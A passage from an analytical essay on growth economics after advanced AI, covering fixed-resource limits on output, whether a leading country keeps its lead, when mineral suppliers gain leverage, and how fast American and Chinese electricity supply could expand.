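Economists analyse this with a formula that has two kinds of input. K is reproducible capital, meaning everything an economy can make more of, including robots and computers. R is an input in fixed supply, such as land. Output Y also depends on the level of technology, A, and on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

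Y = A · [(1 − β) · K^((σ−1)/σ) + β · R^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If K and R both start at 1, β is the share of income that initially goes to the owners of the fixed input.

When σ is below 1, the exponent on K is negative, so the term containing K shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate, and output approaches a ceiling of A · β^(σ/(σ−1)) · R. If σ = 0.5, β = 0.05 and technology doesn't change, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level. An economy with 128 times as many machines then produces only about 17 times as much.

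The height of the ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ, as these figures for β = 0.05 show.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest output, as a multiple of the start | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 13 |
| 1 or above | no bound | no bound |

An input that earns a twentieth of today's income could stop growth almost at once, which would give a leader little time to get ahead. It could also allow thirteen doublings, enough for a leader to complete the 128-fold growth (seven doublings) in the two-country example and keep growing. If σ is above 1, machines can replace the fixed input altogether, and output can grow without limit even if technology doesn't improve.

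The economists John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson estimated this elasticity for energy from US data. They find it is near zero in the short run, because existing machines need a certain amount of energy to run and extra machines cannot replace that energy. It is higher in the long run, after firms have responded to high prices by developing equipment that uses less energy.

Which estimate suits an economy that doubles every year depends on how long it takes to redesign equipment. If that took ten years, as it might with human engineers, the low estimate would apply through all seven doublings, and an energy shortage would stop the leader's growth almost as soon as the shortage began. If AI systems could do the same work in months, the higher, long-run estimate would be a better guide. Both estimates draw on episodes such as the oil shocks of the 1970s, when energy became expensive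 but remained available, rather than on anything like a 128-fold increase in machinery with a fixed energy supply.

### Research against scarcity

An elasticity of exactly 1 gives a simpler formula:

Y = A · K^(1−β) · R^β

Here a 1% increase in machines raises output by (1 − β)%, and a 1% increase in the fixed input raises it by β%. Output has no upper limit, but its growth slows if only the number of machines (K) increases. Davidson attributes this to diminishing returns to capital, meaning that each new machine adds less than the one before if the other inputs stay the same. If a country reinvests a constant share of its output and its number of machines grows 128-fold, the growth rate of its capital falls by about a fifth when β is 0.05 and by about three-fifths when β is 0.2. A follower with fewer machines for the same land would grow faster, so the lead would narrow.

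Better technology can make up for the missing land. A standard way of writing the effect of research is

dA/dt = Y^λ · A^φ

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster discoveries come when a larger economy spends more on research, and it is below 1 if research teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make the next one easier, and negative if they make it harder because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

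Growth accelerates if λ/(1 − φ) exceeds β, or if φ is 1 or more. If capital doubles while the amount of land stays the same, the extra machines supply only 1 − β of a doubling in output, so technology has to supply the remaining β to keep growth steady. In the research equation, technology (A) grows at a steady rate only if Y^λ grows as fast as A^(1−φ), so each doubling of output produces λ/(1 − φ) doublings of technology. If this exceeds β, each round of growth is faster than the last.

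With λ = 1 and φ = −2, for instance, each doubling of output brings a third of a doubling in technology. That is far more than needed to offset a fixed input with β = 0.05, but too little if β = 0.5. Davidson states the general condition as increasing returns to the inputs an economy can accumulate, which here are machines and technology.

An elasticity below 1 makes the condition harder to meet. As machines multiply, a growing share of income goes to whoever owns the fixed input. This share replaces β in the comparison and eventually approaches 1. By then, research has to more than double technology each time output doubles, or growth will slow.

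A ceiling on land or minerals doesn't guarantee that rivals will catch up. A country with 128 times its rival's output can also do far more research, and if it keeps the results to itself, it may keep raising its own ceiling while its rival's does not rise. If the results spread, both ceilings rise and the final ratio again depends on endowments.

### Where the factories would go

Davidson expects a lot of technology to spread by default. In the Forethought essay, he points out that the Chinese developers of the AI model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on training methods from American companies. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with more computing. Foreign buyers of a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

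He also argues that most manufacturing after AGI would take place outside the United States, even if American companies had a large lead in AI. These companies could supply almost unlimited thinking, but it is worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. An American AI system might tell workers at a German factory how to build robots with their existing machines, and both sides would gain. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. Each later generation would start out similarly spread across the world.

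Jevons noticed something similar in British trade. Britain's coal exports supplied foreign manufacturers, and he quoted the opinion that the simplest way to compete with England was to buy its coal.

Limits within the leading country would strengthen this tendency. As good sites for power stations and mines became scarce at home, companies could earn more by building abroad, even before the country reached its ceiling. The lead in the two-country example might then never get as large as the table suggests, because the leader's own firms would have given the follower an early start.

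Who profits from a factory depends on more than its location. An American company with a monopoly on advanced AI could charge German manufacturers nearly everything they gained from using it, but if several AI companies competed, the manufacturers might keep most of the gain. Davidson wonders whether American firms could gradually buy up the world's factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy new technology. He puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. Buying it all at a trillion dollars a year would take four centuries, although profits in a fast-growing economy could be far larger than that. Even if American firms owned factories in Germany, the German government could still tax the factories or, in a crisis, take them over.

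The American government could forbid AI companies from selling their services abroad. Davidson thinks this would cost the companies a large part of their revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese competitors. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries together. German factories would then be inside the leading bloc, and the bloc's energy, land and mineral limits would matter more than America's.

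The argument is most convincing for the first few doublings. Existing factories and skilled workers are valuable at the start because new ones take time to build and train. Once robots can build a complete factory in a few months, a company can put it wherever power and materials are cheapest or wherever its government prefers. If the leading country has blocked exports by then and still has room to expand at home, much of the later growth could happen within its borders.

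### Using a lead while it lasts

The main reply to the catch-up argument is an exception Davidson allows, in which the leader can make its lead permanent by taking new resources before rivals catch up. In his example, a country has 90% of world output when resources in space come within reach. Even if it takes only its proportional share, it keeps 90% of them after everyone else has caught up in technology. In the two-country example, a proportional share would give the leader 80% of any new resources at a lead of four to one, and more than 99% at 128 to one.

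Under steady annual doubling, the leader holds a four-to-one advantage for five years before its rival starts to close the gap. Under accelerating growth, its lead exceeds ten to one for about two years. That may be plenty of time for a country whose factories can double their output in days, although it is not long to negotiate a treaty or occupy territory.

Rivals would have strong reasons to prevent this, and accelerating growth would give them less warning. The lead would grow from four to 128 in under six months. A government that waited for clear evidence that it was falling behind might have no good options left, unless it could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Acting earlier would mean acting while the lead still looked modest and might prove harmless.

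Britain's experience offers some evidence that industrial leads don't automatically become permanent. In the 1860s Britain mined three-fifths of the world's coal, made more than half of the world's iron and had colonies on several continents, yet the United States overtook it within forty years. But Britain was never close to 128 times as productive as its rivals, and it could not realistically have seized resource-rich American territory such as Pennsylvania. Its position was much closer to that of a leader with four times its rival's output.

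## The case that suppliers of scarce inputs gain power

A shortage might benefit whoever owns the scarce input, rather than the leader or its rivals. The owners could charge more for it, and perhaps use it to win political concessions. These are separate claims, though people often treat them as one. A supplier can earn scarcity rent from higher prices without having the leverage to coerce a customer, or have that leverage without earning the rent.

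### Why a fixed input earns more as machines multiply

If factories can make more of everything except land, machine owners will face growing competition while landowners face no new competitors. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman mentions the likely result, that old capital goods could lose value relative to natural resources or the legal right to use them. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Epoch AI's forecast of wages under full automation, also treats land and energy as the likely constraints, on the grounds that investment cannot expand them. This is true of land, but investment can expand energy supply as long as there are good places to put power stations, so much of the rent would go to the owners of those sites.

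The size of the rent depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If each input earns what its last unit adds to output, the earlier formula for output from machines, K, and a fixed resource, R, gives

resource income / machine income = β/(1 − β) · (K/R)^((1−σ)/σ)

where β is the resource's initial share of income, as before. If σ is below 1, the exponent is positive and the resource owners' share rises as machines multiply. At exactly 1 the share stays constant, and above 1 it falls.

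With σ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the right-hand side is K/19. If the number of machines grows tenfold and the resource stays fixed, resource owners earn 10/19 as much as machine owners, and their share of all income rises from 5% to 34%.

| Machines | Output | Resource owners' share | Resource owners' income | Machine owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 2.4 | 4.5 |
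| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 14.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 19.3 | 0.4 |

After the tenfold growth, a unit of the resource earns 48 times as much as it did at the start and a machine earns less than half as much, which illustrates Shulman's remark. The combined income of all machine owners eventually falls too, in this example once there are more than 19 times as many machines as at the start. Trammell explains this fall in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, using labour as the scarce input. If capital is nearly useless without workers, someone who adds capital lowers the income of other capital owners by more than they raise their own. The same logic applies when land is scarce.

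If σ were 2, the resource owners' share would instead fall from 5% to 1.6% after tenfold growth. Research could also prevent the share from rising. If new designs let each tonne of the resource do the work of ten, the share would stay at 5%, although the owners would still earn ten times their original income.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, think a fixed resource is unlikely to limit output in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, that share is not noticeably rising, and the world's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the ground. These are good reasons to expect little rent at first, but they are weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year, since it would grow five-thousandfold in just over twelve years.

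### Who would collect it

If the resource lies inside the leading country and its citizens own it, the rent moves income from machine owners to landowners, and the country as a whole loses nothing. If foreigners own it, the leader in the tenfold example pays them about a third of its output. The leader would then have less to reinvest, while a rival with its own deposits could keep all of its income.

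Location doesn't settle who gets the money, because a foreign company can own a mine and the local government can tax that company. Shulman accepts that countries have very unequal amounts of land. Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. But he points out that many resources lie in international waters, and that if the planet's capacity to shed heat became the limit, governments might divide that capacity into quotas. Countries could then receive rent in proportion to their population or some other agreed measure. A small, crowded country might do well under such an agreement despite having almost no land.

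### Getting rich without being able to coerce

A thousand landowners can all collect rent without any of them having leverage. If one refuses to sell, that owner loses the sale and the buyer buys from another.

Suppose instead that one company held all of the resource in the example, after machines had grown tenfold. By withholding 47% of the supply, it would raise the price enough to increase its income by 11%. Total output would fall by 24%. The company could do this for profit alone, but a government with the same control could also offer to release the withheld supply in return for something it wanted.

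A supplier can also have leverage while earning very little rent. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of gallium, a metal that makes up a negligible share of a chip's cost and comes almost entirely from one country. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, even a tenfold rise in its price would raise that cost by less than 1%. If a chipmaker needs gallium and cannot get any, however, it cannot make chips. Akimitsu concludes that the danger in such cases is losing the input rather than paying more for it.

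A country's income from a mineral is a poor guide to its power over customers. Copper might bring in a great deal of rent in a fast-growing economy, but many countries mine it. Gallium earns little, but a government that controls nearly all of it can stop other countries' factories.

### When dependence becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade gives countries political power. Trade benefits both partners, so either can threaten to end it. The threat gives one country power over the other if the other would lose more and would find the loss slow and painful to repair.

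Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which drew in the trade of smaller Eastern European countries by paying above world prices for their exports, and they came to depend on it as a customer. *RARE/EARTH* (Nelson, 2025) cites Hirschman to explain how countries with the minerals that AI needs could gain influence, but in Hirschman's example the large buyer had power over its suppliers.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished sensitivity, the immediate harm to a country, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after it has changed its policies. A supplier's lasting power comes from its buyers' vulnerability. If two countries each imported a third of their oil, an embargo would hurt both equally in the first month. A country that could open wells at home at moderate cost would soon recover, while one without oil would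 stay vulnerable.

A month's delay in getting a scarce input probably does more harm in a fast-growing economy, because output would otherwise have grown more in that month. An economy that doubles every year grows by about 6% a month. But the harm probably also ends sooner if machines can quickly design and build a replacement.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the argument in 2019 with the idea of "weaponized interdependence". Hirschman had looked mainly at pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman looked at networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. In Akimitsu's summary, a state with legal authority over a hub can deny its adversaries access, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also gather information from whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. A government that requires export licences for a mineral may get some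 of both, because applicants have to tell it who they are and what they want to make.

A country with no ore can therefore have a supplier's leverage if everyone sends their ore there for refining. Countries with rich mines may have no leverage if they can sell only to those refineries.

### Five conditions for leverage

A supplier's threat to withhold an input works when the buyer would lose less by giving in than by holding out. If a cut-off would lose the buyer L a month and finding another source would take T months, the supplier can demand concessions worth up to about L × T. The buyer must also believe that the supplier would carry out the threat, which depends on what the supplier would lose by doing so. The threat therefore works only under five conditions.

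1. There are few suppliers. If many firms in different countries sell the input, the buyer switches to another and T is close to zero. Several suppliers can be few enough if they act together.
2. Substitutes are poor. If another material does the job nearly as well, L is small. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) adds that a substitute may exist on paper but still be unusable in the time available, because manufacturers first have to qualify it for the product.
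3. Replacement is slow. Even a monopolist has little leverage if a competitor could open within weeks.
4. The supplier can bear the lost sales. It needs savings, other exports or other customers to outlast the buyer.
5. The buyer cannot retaliate, at least not with anything that would hurt the supplier more than the cut-off hurts the buyer.

If there are many suppliers, good substitutes or quick replacements, the buyer has little to fear from any supplier, and the other conditions hardly matter. A stockpile also helps the buyer because it can cover part of the wait for a replacement. Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, notes that governments are stockpiling rare earths, and compares this with Hirschman's account of states that used trade to build up reserves. But fast growth shortens the time a stockpile lasts. If an economy's use of a mineral doubled every year, a stockpile equal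 to two years of current use would run out in about 15 months.

High rent has mixed effects on a supplier's leverage. A supplier that has collected it for years can afford to stop selling for a while, but loses more income each month it does. High prices also give the buyer a reason to look for alternatives before any dispute begins. The price of a cheap, obscure input gives the buyer no such reason, and its supplier loses little by withholding it.

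### A supplier that needs the leader

This view is hardest to defend for a country that has minerals the leader needs but depends on the leader for AI, machines or protection. The closest current example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt. Nelson describes it as both indispensable to the AI industry and marginalised from it, and argues that countries like this export raw materials while a few rich countries export far more valuable technology.

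Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, quantify Hirschman's idea. They used a table of the 2022 world economy, covering 80 economies and 50 industries, to simulate an end to trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of economies. Buyers and sellers in the model try to shift the lost trade to their other existing partners, but 30% of it is not replaced. In the median pair, one economy loses 4.4 times as large a share of its economic activity as the other.

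The Congo would lose 8.9% of its economic activity if it stopped trading with China, which buys its copper and cobalt and supplies much of what its mines use. China would lose almost nothing. Larger exporters of raw materials are in a similar position.

| Exporter | Its loss if trade with China ends | China's loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 3.3% | 0.75% | 4.4 |
| Indonesia | 2.8% | 0.41% | 6.9 |
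| Brazil | 2.8% | 0.49% | 5.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2.3% | 0.44% | 5.2 |
| Russia | 1.9% | 0.49% | 3.8 |

Size explains most of this, because the same lost trade is a smaller fraction of a larger economy. This is a serious problem for the idea that suppliers would gain power over a leader, since the leader's economy would keep growing.

However, the simulation is better at measuring general dependence than at finding chokepoints. Its 50 industries are too broad to show the loss of a single mineral, and it assumes that 30% of lost trade is irreplaceable for every good, from shirts to gallium. It estimates a smaller loss for the United States (0.6%) than for China (1.4%), but Chinese refiners dominate several minerals that American manufacturers need, so the true American loss could be much larger for a few inputs.

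The Congo's cobalt may well meet the conditions of few suppliers, poor substitutes and slow replacement. But the country would struggle to bear the lost sales if it withheld cobalt, and its main customer has many ways to retaliate. Advanced AI could weaken a supplier's position further. If the leader's software ran a country's mines, hospitals and air defences, the leader might be able to switch them off in minutes, while its own factories ran for weeks on stored ore. Machines already delivered would leave the country less exposed if it could run and repair them itself.

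Such a country can still get something for its minerals. Nelson mentions Ukraine's negotiations with the United States over deals that exchange minerals for security. That is closer to an ordinary sale than to coercion, since Ukraine needed protection at least as much as the United States needed minerals. Hirschman also later saw more room for the weaker side. In *Beyond asymmetry*, a critical look back at his 1945 book, he argues that a dependent country usually works harder to escape its dependence than the dominant country works to maintain it.

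A mineral-rich country can best escape the leader's pressure by having another customer. If a rival could also provide AI, machines and protection, the country could make the two compete for its minerals, and the leader's threat to withdraw what it provides would be much weaker. Suppliers therefore probably have the most leverage over a leader when the race is close. A leader with 90% of world output would have little to fear from a supplier with nobody else to trade with.

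China and Russia could already survive lost sales and deter many kinds of retaliation. Both have nuclear weapons, and China also has a huge industrial base and its own AI companies. But if the United States led in AI, a Chinese embargo would mostly help a rival catch up rather than shift power to a third party. Australia and Canada also have plenty of minerals, but they are American allies and would need a strong reason to use those minerals as leverage against the United States.

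### Paying, threatening or replacing

Critics of the idea that suppliers would gain power can argue that a vastly larger buyer could pay almost any price. Suppose a supplier's economy is 1% of the size of the leader's, and the leader's then doubles seven times while the supplier's stays the same. Paying the supplier a sum equal to its entire annual output would cost the leader less than 0.01% of its own. The leader could also threaten sanctions or force, or put millions of machines to work on a substitute.

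Bhattathiripad and Veetil find some evidence that money helps the stronger side. Their main simulation holds prices fixed, so buyers cannot bid for scarce goods. Letting prices adjust usually reduced the more powerful country's losses by more than the weaker country's, and the gap between their losses widened more often than it narrowed.

But willingness to pay doesn't increase supply quickly. A high price can draw existing stocks away from other buyers, which helps a great deal when the supplier has refused to sell to one country but still sells to the rest of the world. New refineries, however, still take time to build. The supply of by-products is especially slow to respond to price. Refiners recover gallium while processing aluminium ore, and gallium is worth too little for them to process much more ore just to get it. They could recover more from the ore they already process, but they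 would need equipment to do it.

A supplier that refuses money may want something the leader values more, such as a share in the leader's technology or a promise not to use force. The leader's wealth is then less useful, because the leader would have to give up part of its advantage to meet the supplier's demands in full.

The delay matters more when the leader's rival is close behind. Suppose the leader has four times its rival's output and both double every year. If a cut-off stopped only the leader's growth, its lead would fall to 2.8 times the rival's output after six months and to twice after a year, and would disappear after two years. Losing one mineral would rarely stop a whole economy, but losing chips might nearly stop one whose growth consists largely of building robots. A small supplier could never overtake the leader this way, though it might determine which of two large countries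 came out ahead.

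## How fast electricity supply can grow

Almost everything an automated economy would build takes electricity to make and more to run. At its current growth rate, American electricity supply would double in about 26 years, far too slowly for an economy that doubles every year or two. This could limit the leading economy for a long time, or only until robots are building the power stations.

### American and Chinese supply today

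Engineers measure the most power a station can deliver at any moment in gigawatts (GW), and the electricity it produces over time in terawatt-hours (TWh). A one-GW station running at full power all year produces 8.76 TWh.

Americans used a record 4,195 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to US Energy Information Administration (EIA) figures in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. The International Energy Agency reports in *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* that this was 2% more than in 2024, and that data centres accounted for about half of the increase. The EIA expects generation to grow by 2.7% in 2026, to almost 4,390 TWh, and by 1.2% in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026).

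New capacity figures overstate how much the electricity supply will grow. Developers added 53 GW of capacity in 2025, the most since 2002, and planned another 86 GW for 2026, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). But 24 GW of the plan is batteries, which store electricity without producing any, and 43 GW is solar farms, which produce nothing at night. If solar farms average a quarter of their rated output and wind farms a third, the plants planned for 2026 would supply at most 21 GW on average, or about 4% of American supply, before subtracting the old plants that close. Projects also run late. In the first half of 2026, operators installed only 8.3 GW of the batteries planned for the year, the EIA (2026) found.

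China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and its supply is growing faster. The Chinese totals below are rounded from National Energy Administration figures. China's solar count includes rooftop panels, while the American count covers only large solar farms. The data-centre forecasts come from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
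| Electricity used in 2025 | 4,195 TWh | about 10,400 TWh |
| Growth in 2025 | 2% | 5% |
| Solar capacity added in 2025 | 27 GW | about 315 GW |
| Expected rise in data-centre use, 2024 to 2030 | 240 TWh | 175 TWh |

China's electricity use rose by roughly 500 TWh in 2025, about six times the American increase. At that rate, China adds enough supply every six months to cover six years of expected growth in American data centres. It could probably add supply faster, since it makes 20 times as many solar panels a year as the United States, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Casey Handmer*, an interview with a solar entrepreneur. China also does not depend on solar alone. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, notes that coal remains central to Chinese energy security and that no other country is building nuclear plants on the same scale.

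### How much American power will arrive by 2030

RAND, a policy research organisation, warned in *To Meet AI Energy Demands* (2025) that AI's needs alone might exceed the grid's net available capacity by 2030. According to RAND figures reported in TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026), developers plan to add 151 GW to the grid by 2030 and another 149 GW "behind the meter", meaning on a customer's own site. RAND subtracts projects that developers are unlikely to finish, stations due to close, and capacity that can't be relied on when demand peaks, which leaves 82 GW (33 GW on the grid and 49 GW behind the meter).

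Much of the difference between 300 GW and 82 GW comes from weather-dependent sources. The Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC, which has an interest in selling gas, estimates in *Energy-AI Nexus* that 45 GW of new computing would need 50 GW of gas plants or 150 GW of renewables.

American electricity demand peaked at a record 760 GW on 29 July 2025, according to the Niskanen Center's *The Arithmetic of Availability*. An extra 82 GW over five years is 11% of that peak, or about a seventh of a doubling.

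The new capacity will also be unevenly spread. Most of the planned grid additions are in Texas, and RAND found that some other regions could lose more capacity than they gain. PJM runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its auction for capacity in 2028 and 2029 ended 6.8 GW short of what it needs for reliability, EconoTimes reported in December 2026. Building data centres where power is available helps only a little. RAND rated 22 possible sites in *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026), and most had only moderate potential.

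### Connections, permits, turbines and transformers

Before connecting a power station, a developer has to wait while the grid operator studies whether the new supply would overload any lines, and may then have to pay for upgrades. If another project drops out, the operator often has to repeat the study. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted about 2,600 GW of projects waiting at the end of 2023, roughly twice the capacity of all existing American power stations, though most of these projects will never be built.

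In *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026), RAND narrowed 66 barriers to 17 that federal policy could help remove by 2030, then estimated how much capacity such reforms could release.

| Obstacle | Example of a reform | Extra capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Review many similar projects together, use federal land | 16–54 GW |
| Grid connection | Let new plants share or take over existing connections | 65–130 GW |
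| Underused power lines | Adjust each line's limit to the weather | 0–7 GW |
| Backup and on-site generators | Pay data centres to use their own power in emergencies | 11–106 GW |
| Total | | 92–297 GW |

Connection reform helps the most because the wires already exist. A solar farm needs its full connection only around midday, so a battery or gas plant could use it the rest of the time. The power-line reform works because lines shed heat faster on cold, windy days and can then safely carry more current. Permits are slow because several agencies may each have to approve a project, and environmental reviews can take years.

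The upper end of the total, 297 GW, is optimistic. RAND adds the four ranges together, but it also argues that the obstacles depend on one another, since a faster permit does little for a project still waiting for a grid connection. More than a third of the 297 GW is backup and on-site generation, which helps when the grid is under stress but may add little energy over a year. Even if all 297 GW came on top of the earlier 82 GW, American capacity would grow by about half by 2030, or 0.6 of a doubling.

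Equipment shortages also limit how fast supply can grow. Three companies, based in the United States, Germany and Japan, make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by 2025 they had sold several years of production in advance. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, can take two years or more to arrive. Manufacturers build each one to order, with a core of special steel that few mills produce. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus*, published in 2026, identifies similar weaknesses in the supply of equipment for the grid, on-site power and temporary generators. A few producers, notably in China, make some of the necessary parts, according to IEA findings reported by Enlit.

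AI would help with some of these delays sooner than others. Software could do the connection studies in hours, because much of the work is calculation that engineers now do by hand. Building turbines and transformers faster takes factories as well as designs, so that would have to wait for robots. Permits depend on law and neighbours' objections, and a government that felt it was losing a race could waive them long before a robot workforce existed.

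### Whether the demand is real

The severity of the American shortage depends on how much power data centres will need, and forecasts differ widely. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites industry data showing that over 80 GW of new data-centre capacity could open in the United States by 2030 and use more than 800 TWh a year. The 800 TWh figure looks too high, since 80 GW running every hour of the year would use about 700 TWh.

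The IEA's forecast of 240 TWh of growth is equivalent to an average of 27 GW. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* expects the world's data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, so the CSIS figure for new American sites alone is close to the IEA's world total. RAND's 82 GW would cover the IEA's 27 GW of data centre growth three times over, though homes and factories will also need some of that supply. Data centres would need all 82 GW if the CSIS figure is right.

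There are good reasons to doubt the higher forecasts. Developers often propose one data centre to several utilities while looking for the best offer, so totals based on applications count some projects more than once. The IEA warns that growth will depend on whether investors keep expecting good returns. The University of Houston's *Growing the US Electricity System* adds that only a few huge companies may be able to raise the money, and that utilities increasingly require these companies to supply their own power, which could slow them down.

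But the demand is real. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA reports that data centres' total use rose by 17% that year, even though energy use per AI task is falling rapidly. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and planned to invest 75% more in 2026. Some of that demand could also be flexible, although RAND assumes that data centres always need full power. A data centre that agrees to cut back during the few hours of the year when the grid is most strained could connect sooner and would need fewer new power stations.

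None of these forecasts assumes that AI replaces the workforce. In Binder's figures, a server that replaces about 130 workers draws 12 kilowatts, or about 90 watts per worker. At that rate, replacing the thinking of all 160 million or so American workers would take roughly 15 GW, less than the IEA expects data centres to add by 2030. But matching a human brain could take a hundred times more computing than Binder's central estimate, which would raise the total to 1,500 GW, three times the country's average supply today. So a power shortage might barely affect the automation of thinking, or it might be the main limit on it.

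### When robots build the power stations

Binder's growth rates describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries. The second instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the current American economy and calculates the quickest way to reach that mix. It assumes that robots and AI can do every job from the first day, that consumption stays at its current level, and that existing trade continues. A planner decides at each moment which industries to expand, limited by the equipment available.

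Machinery and metals double within months, but utilities, the industry that includes electricity, take years.

| Utilities output | Years, current plant use | Years, round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These times assume that new equipment works as soon as it is paid for. An average construction delay of three to six months lengthens the first doubling in the round-the-clock case from 2.4 years to about four. If people also consumed half of the economy's output, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

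Electricity supply grows slowly for two reasons. First, the energy industry is already large. Machinery is only about 1% of American output, so the rest of the economy can easily supply the steel and electricity to double it. Doubling the energy industry takes far more equipment, and the country has too few machine-making plants to supply it quickly, so the planner has to expand those plants first. Second, power stations need a lot of equipment, about $7.60 worth for every dollar of annual output in today's mix.

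The second doubling is faster because the machine-making plants already exist by then. Binder finds few other ways to speed up the first doubling. Converting or scrapping existing buildings would save a few months at most, because most of them are homes, shops and offices that people still use or that would make poor factories. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help, because the machine-making industries can't use the extra money.

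A simpler model in the same instalment shows why a slow start costs less than one might expect. Suppose investors put a share s of national output each year into a separate, fully automated economy that reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If producing a dollar of output a year takes κ dollars of capital, the automated economy matches the old one after

t = (1/g) · ln(1 + gκ/s)

years. Because s sits inside a logarithm, it has little effect. Binder finds that total output doubles in about five years if investors contribute 13% of output, roughly what Americans now invest in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they contribute just 0.1%.

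Binder's estimate of 4.3 years for the first doubling would require the United States to add about 1,000 TWh of annual supply each year, compared with a little over 100 TWh in 2026. China already adds about 500 TWh a year with human workers, so the United States would have to build at twice China's current pace, with robots doing the work. That seems believable, although China has more than four times as many people and took decades to build the industries that make its pace possible.

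The estimate leaves out delays unrelated to production. A country could have the equipment to double its power supply in four years and still take ten because landowners and courts blocked the transmission lines. The estimate also assumes that full automation arrives all at once. If robots spread gradually over a decade, much of the new machine-making industry might already exist by the time they could do all the work, and the remaining delay would be shorter than Binder estimates.

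### How far fossil fuels could go

The obvious first way to increase supply is to burn more fuel. Natural gas and coal will provide about 56% of American electricity in 2026, according to the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Gas and coal plants are also cheap to build for the power they deliver. An appendix to the first instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the fuel would last.

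The world has used 1,572 billion barrels of oil and can recover about 1,500 billion more with current technology. Binder estimates that a third of past use, about 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist now, and that people burned the rest in things like cars and furnaces. Duplicating that capital would therefore take another 500 billion barrels, or 700 billion to 1,000 billion counting the fuel burned during construction. A capital stock five times today's would take 2,500 billion to 3,500 billion barrels, well over the 1,500 billion that are recoverable.

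The one-third share is a rough guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day, so the remaining oil would last 41 years at the current rate. If use doubled every year, it would last 4.9 years, by the formula for the life of a stock. Gas would last longer, and Binder expects it to become a serious constraint at eight to ten times today's capital stock. Coal is plentiful enough for any economy Binder considers, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

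Binder then replaces fossil fuels with electricity throughout the model. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, so one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel, and total electricity demand rises by only 42%. The growth rates below assume that plants run round the clock and that equipment costs match forecasts for 2030.

| Source of power | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
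|---|---|---|
| Today's mostly fossil mix | 0.79 | 11 |
| Solar without storage | 0.68 | 12 |
| Wind | 0.65 | 13 |
| Fossil, with oil and gas needing five times the equipment | 0.58 | 14 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 |

In each row, a single source supplies the whole country, which isn't how anyone would build a grid. A mixture could do better than solar with batteries, for example by running some factories only when the sun shines. But solar could also do worse, because four hours of storage won't supply a country through the night, let alone through a cloudy week in winter.

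A country willing to burn fossil fuels would outgrow one that used only solar and batteries, but perhaps not by much. If both started equal, the fossil-fuelled economy would be about 1.8 times as large as the other by the time it had doubled twice. A world growing at that pace would by then be running short of oil, but one country growing alone could buy other countries' oil and continue for longer. A country with plenty of coal, such as China or the United States, could continue longer still if its government ignored the climate.

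### Energy payback time as a limit on growth

A fleet of solar panels needs one energy payback time to produce enough energy for a second fleet. Even if a country uses all its electricity to make panels,

growth rate ≤ 1 / energy payback time

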